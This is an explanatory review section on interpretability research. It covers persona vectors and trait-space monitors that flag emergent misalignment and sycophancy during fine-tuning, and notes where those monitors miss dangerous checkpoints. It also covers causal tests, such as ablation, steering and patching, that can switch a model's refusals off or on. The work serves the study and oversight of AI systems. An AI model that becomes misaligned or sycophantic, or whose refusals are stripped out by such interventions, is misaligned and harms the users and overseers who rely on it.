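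### Persona vectors as forecasts

The closest equivalent for language models is the persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of the trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other.

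According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning had moved a model along such a vector and how strongly the model then expressed the trait. If $\bar h_{\text{before}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{after}}$ are the average activations on a fixed set of prompts, and $v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the shift is

$$(\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}) \cdot v.$$

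This is useful for monitoring but forecasts little, because the fine-tuned model already exists and one could ask it questions instead. Chen and colleagues also proposed a use that comes closer to a forecast, which is to project the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning and flag datasets likely to instill the trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) credits them with showing that persona vectors can identify such data, and reports higher accuracy from combining concept vectors with estimates of each example's influence on training.

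Much of the later work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, behaves badly on unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) identified a "toxic persona" feature that can predict whether a model will become misaligned in this way.

The same marker can also move in opposite directions under different fine-tuning methods. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, moved activations toward a misalignment direction, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.15, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. Full fine-tuning can still produce misalignment; *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing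 Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a rate of 21.4% for a fully fine-tuned model of this size. Someone applying the rule "more movement toward the persona means more misalignment", developed on LoRA models, would have been falsely reassured about that model.

The vectors can also depend on context. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted them while models were playing different characters and found that the same trait was represented differently in each. Probes built from the default assistant may therefore become less accurate when a user asks for role-play. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, leaves open whether its map of traits transfers between models or still holds after fine-tuning.

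### A monitor tested on new datasets

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compared a persona vector with several alternatives that require less computation. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. During LoRA fine-tuning, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through each model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

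For each model, they fitted a formula relating these seven numbers to the rate of misaligned answers in runs on four datasets, then applied it to runs on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 new checkpoints.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
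| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear formula | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector, linear formula | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total distance moved, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector flagged most dangerous checkpoints but also many safe ones. Its AUROC was slightly lower than that of the total distance the activations had moved, a baseline that requires no knowledge of personas. The seven traits clearly beat that baseline only when combined with a nonlinear formula. The content of the traits mattered, since a random forest missed more dangerous checkpoints when they were replaced with seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality (36.9%), or with random directions (43.9%).

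The researchers also checked whether the monitor merely detected large changes. They fine-tuned each model on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless ones. In the Llama model, harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

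This is strong evidence that the monitor works on new datasets, but it rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it triggered before misaligned answers crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioral test.

The monitors were also less reliable on new models and training methods. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models worked well on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but on a Qwen model of the same size, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and the linear formula missed 34.5%. Recalibrating on the Qwen model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning. They also failed when a model started out misaligned, and recalibration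 did not fix this.

### Forecasting from behavior alone

A forecast of how fine-tuning will spread a trait also has to compete with one that uses no activations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the behavior appeared in others, such as cooking or home repairs. They found that the two rates usually follow

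$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for about 31% of questions in the new domain. At 84% on medical questions, the forecast would be about 62%.

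Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models, and it explained at least 90% of the variance in each of the 14 main pairs of domains. In a harder test, they fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median share of variance explained was still 94% for sycophancy but fell to 67% for unsafe answers.

This forecast also depends on the training method. Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved models along the same line, but updating only the last three layers made the line for unsafe answers flatter. OLMo was also an exception. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, it had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

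Persona vectors may have an advantage before training begins, because measuring a trait from behavior in even one domain requires a fine-tuned model and a few hundred graded answers. After training, they are useful only if they improve on a forecast made from those answers. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could fine-tune several new models, predict each model's rate of unsafe answers in an untested domain, once from its shift along a persona vector and once from its answers in the training domain, and compare the errors.

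## Deciding when an intervention is needed

A persona vector or a CKA score can predict behavior without causing it, just as a barometer can predict rain. Air pressure affects both the barometer's needle and the weather, so the needle's position helps predict rain even though moving it by hand won't change the weather.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives red hair as an example of a medical marker. Studies have linked it to how people respond to painkillers, so an anesthetist could use hair color to help choose a dose without knowing why the two are related. Dyeing a patient's hair wouldn't change the right dose. If many patients dyed their hair, though, predictions based on hair color would become less accurate, because it would no longer be a good guide to their genes.

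Forecasting new cases like the ones already tested requires only a stable association between representational similarity and behavior. Fine-tuning can break that association, so a forecast about fine-tuned models needs a test on models fine-tuned in the same way. A claim that steering a model or removing a feature will change the model's behavior needs evidence from that intervention.

### What each kind of evidence supports

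*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing three kinds of question, and illustrates them with refusal.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association: do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusals |
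| Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusals under the tested conditions | Whether other mechanisms matter, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) |
| Counterfactual: would a different activation have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked in this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

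Counterfactual questions are easier to study in networks than in brains, because an analyst can rerun a prompt with the same random seed and change one activation. Joshi and colleagues caution that the answer still depends on what else the analyst holds fixed.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. A typical example was a probing result described with a verb such as "encodes", which can suggest that the model uses the information. The study attributes this to unsettled terminology and doesn't conclude that the findings were unreliable.

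### Putting brain activity into a network

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, tested the match that correlational studies had found between early visual areas and early network layers. They put brain activity into VGG-16, an image classifier, for each combination of brain region and layer. The activity came from brain scans of people and electrode recordings from macaques, all made while the subjects looked at images.

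1. They fitted a linear map from the brain activity to the layer's activations for the same images, using seven eighths of the data.
2. For the remaining images, they replaced the layer's activations with the mapped brain activity and ran the rest of the network.
3. They checked whether the network recognized the object. For the macaque data, they compared its output with its normal output for the image.

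Activity from every region worked best in the later layers, even activity from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. Yet when Sexton and Love applied the usual correlational analysis to the macaque data, they found the familiar match. They propose that most activity in early areas reflects simple visual details, while a smaller part carries information about the object that later areas send back. The timing of the macaque recordings supported this. Overall firing in V4, the earlier area, first predicted firing in the later inferotemporal cortex, but information about the object first flowed from the inferotemporal cortex to V4.

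One objection is that early layers need more detailed input than brain recordings provide. Sexton and Love reply that a region can't correspond to a layer if its recorded activity can't drive that layer. They also found that image pixels worked best as input to the earliest layers, so the method is not inherently biased toward later ones. But the recordings could still be too coarse for early layers, so the result may partly reflect the recording method.

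The experiment shows that the network's readout can use information in brain activity after a linear mapping. It doesn't show that the brain uses that information, because nobody changed the brain activity and measured the effect on behavior. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (Toneva, Williams and colleagues, 2022) makes a related point about experiments that control only what people see or hear. Such experiments can show that a stimulus affects a brain region, but not that the region's activity is essential for processing it.

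The equivalent test for Models A and B is to stitch them together and compare the stitched model's refusals with B's own, prompt by prompt. Close agreement would show that B's readout can use A's layer, but would not show which features it uses.

### Removing information that a probe can decode

We can test whether a network uses a feature by removing it. In the four-prompt example, a probe decodes harm perfectly in both P and Q. If we set each network's harm neuron to its average value of 3 for every prompt, P stops refusing, because its readout requires a value above 3. Q still refuses the same two English prompts.

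In larger networks, information is usually spread over many neurons. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a property from BERT's last layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions the classifier used, and repeated both steps until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict the words in a sentence.

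Deleting anything from a layer can cause damage, so one control deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Another control gave the property's correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. If performance recovered, the missing property could account for the damage.

BERT's original accuracy was about 94%, which is high because the words to be predicted were visible in the input.

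| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
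| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well, but deleting the boundary information from the last layer slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how important the property was for word prediction. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and deleted the boundary information from those layers, the deletion had the largest effect in the middle layers.

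The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because deleting 738 directions from a layer of 768 neurons destroys nearly everything the layer encodes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes all linearly decodable information about the property. Each cell gives word accuracy after deleting the property, followed by accuracy after deleting random directions.

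| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, random deletions did more damage than deleting the property in two of the three tests. The newer methods deleted at most 45 directions and consistently did more damage than random deletions. These results support the conclusion that BERT uses this grammatical information, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. For grammatical relations, accuracy drops by 7 to 15 percentage points with the newer methods, compared with about 85 with the original.

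All three methods remove only linearly decodable information, and later layers can sometimes recover it. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad part-of-speech categories from one of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the input words, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. If removing information about harm from one layer of Model B had no effect on its refusals, later layers might have reconstructed that information.

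### Steering along a predictive direction

Steering changes the strength of a feature without deleting it. The analyst takes a direction $v$, such as the weights of a probe that predicts refusal, and adds a multiple of it to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the readout is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes its output by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$. Adding a direction at right angles to $w$ therefore has no effect, even if that direction predicts behavior perfectly. For example, adding any amount to Q's harm neuron changes none of Q's refusals, but subtracting 2 from its language neuron stops them all.

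Joshi and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who induced refusals by steering, and Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that steering along a direction a probe had found did not reliably change behavior. Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering vector a "control handle". It can change the behavior, but it need not correspond to a single concept that the model uses.

Suppose one neuron represents harm, another represents dangerous topics, and the readout uses only the harm neuron. If harm and topic always coincide in the training prompts, a probe may weight the two neurons equally. Steering along the probe's direction then changes the readout 71% as much as steering the same distance along harm alone. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the model uses topic to decide whether to refuse.

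A very large push may disrupt the model so badly that it no longer produces a recognizable refusal. The analyst should therefore keep the changed activations within their usual range, compare the effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction, and check that the model still answers ordinary questions properly.

### A network with two paths to refusal

Interventions can give misleading results when several parts of a network can do the same job. Here is a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, adapted to refusal. Suppose a network has two neurons, Left and Right, that both turn on for harmful prompts and off for harmless ones. The network refuses if either is on.

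An analyst who only records activations finds that the Left and Right neurons each predict refusal perfectly. The network might use either neuron or both, and the recordings fit all three explanations. This is called underspecification.

The analyst then switches off each neuron in turn.

| Change | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Switch off Left | Still refuses every harmful prompt |
| Switch off Right | Still refuses every harmful prompt |
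| Switch off both | Refuses nothing |
| Switch on Left for a harmless prompt | Refuses it |
| Switch on Right for a harmless prompt | Refuses it |

A behavior is overdetermined when each of two or more mechanisms is enough to produce it. If those mechanisms are two neurons, switching off one at a time would make it seem that neither matters. Larger networks can also compensate for damage. *The Dead Salmons* cites McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that removing apparently important components sometimes did not change behavior because other pathways took over.

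A common way to test an explanation is to switch off everything it leaves out and check that the behavior remains. Three explanations of the refusal pass this test: only the Left neuron matters, only the Right neuron matters, or both matter. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple. Switching on one neuron at a time for a harmless prompt settles the matter. Switching on Left makes the network refuse, which wouldn't happen if only Right mattered. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the possible explanations.

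Patching, which means copying part of an activation from one run into another, can also create an effect that doesn't occur in normal use. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations are (2, 0) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The readout ignores the first neuron and refuses whenever the second exceeds 0.5, which never happens in normal use. If we copy only the component along the diagonal direction from the harmful run into the harmless run, the result is (1, 1), and the network refuses. This refusal comes from a path that these prompts never use, so it isn't evidence that the network uses the difference between them. Copying the whole activation gives (2, 0), which has no effect.

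Lampinen and colleagues also point out that analysts usually intervene on features that probes or principal components have already revealed, so they can miss important features that account for little of the activity. They add that a strong intervention can hide other causes. For example, switching on Left makes the two-path network refuse every prompt, so an analyst could overlook Right.

### When a pattern counts as a representation

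Lampinen and colleagues adopt a pragmatic criterion for calling a pattern of activity a representation of something. The information must be reliably decodable from the pattern, and changing the pattern must change the system's behavior in the expected way. This is stricter than calling any layer's activations a representation.

P's harm neuron meets both conditions. Q's harm neuron and phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer meet only the first. Both neurons in the two-path network can qualify, because the criterion doesn't require a unique mechanism and switching on either one causes a refusal. An analyst who only switched them off one at a time would wrongly reject both.

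### Useful markers without a causal explanation

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge an interpretation by whether it predicts behavior on new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. A model could check that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or that the brackets were correctly nested. Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. But when a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that were incorrectly nested, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

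Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. The researchers looked for heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. If a model had a head that did this on familiar strings, the model usually followed the nesting rule on new strings.

Making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens reduced accuracy on the new strings in models whose heads focused on the misplaced brackets, but improved it in models whose heads focused on the other positions. The presence of the second kind of head predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the head's attention pattern interfered with that rule. In 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions, another attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, although removing the pattern barely changed the outputs.

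The experiment also shows the risk of testing interventions only on familiar inputs. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24.

These were small models with known rules, and predicting a large language model's behavior would be harder. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested language models on tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. Features with a causal role in the models' behavior were better than features chosen without regard to causation at predicting whether the models would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. Finding causes may help researchers choose markers that keep working under a distribution shift, although a marker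 doesn't have to be a cause to predict behavior.

Joshi and colleagues similarly argue against judging interpretability methods only by their practical success. Success on one set of inputs supports a prediction about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first set and fail on the second. This is a good objection to untested extrapolation. But if the analyst has already tested the marker on several samples of the new kind of input, the prediction doesn't need a causal explanation.

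Li and colleagues are therefore right that a marker can be useful before anyone understands it, as Chou and colleagues also argued from medicine. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, we can't infer from a marker's usefulness what will happen if someone changes it. A developer who wants to strengthen B's refusals by increasing its similarity to A therefore needs causal evidence. This evidence isn't necessary for a customer who only wants to know how often B refuses.

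### The smallest useful intervention on Models A and B

The analyst wants to know whether the geometry that A and B share helps produce their refusals. The simplest test changes one direction in one layer of each model. It uses the balanced set of 512 prompts described earlier, in which harm and dangerous topics vary independently.

1. Choose the pair of layers and find each model's harm direction on half the prompts. The harm direction is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Topic cancels out because the set is balanced. Scale the direction to length 1 and call it $u$.
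2. On the other half, delete this direction from both layers and recompute debiased CKA. If the score barely changes, it mostly reflects something else, and the rest of the experiment can't justify using the score to predict refusals.
3. For the 128 harmful prompts in this half, move each activation along $u$ to the average position of harmless prompts:

$$h' = h + (m - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Here $m$ is the average of $u \cdot h$ over the harmless prompts used in step 1. Make the change at every token, using averages from the same kind of position, and record whether the model still refuses.
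4. For the 128 harmless prompts, set $m$ to the average for harmful prompts and check whether the model starts refusing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with changes of the same size along a random direction and along the topic direction. Check that the replies remain coherent.

The analyst should decide in advance how large an effect would count. Detecting a large effect doesn't take many prompts. Suppose B still refuses 116 of the 128 harmful prompts after the random change but only 40 after the harm change. The difference is 59 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.

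| Result in Model B | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The harm change stops refusals of harmful prompts and causes refusals of harmless ones; the controls do neither | B's refusals depend on this direction for prompts like these |
| It causes refusals but doesn't stop them | The direction can trigger refusal, but B has another path or reconstructs the information later |
| It stops refusals but doesn't cause them | B needs this direction together with something else |
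| It does neither | There is no evidence that B uses this direction at this layer, though the score could still be a useful marker |
| The random change has a similar effect | The intervention is too disruptive to interpret |

If A and B both give the first result, and deleting the harm direction substantially lowers their CKA, the analyst has evidence that part of their shared geometry affects refusals in both models. The models could still refuse different requests, because their thresholds may differ or the same request may fall at different points along the direction in each model. To extend the claim to requests disguised as fiction, the analyst would have to repeat the intervention on those requests. To claim that the link will survive further training, the analyst would have to run the same test on a copy of B that has been trained further.
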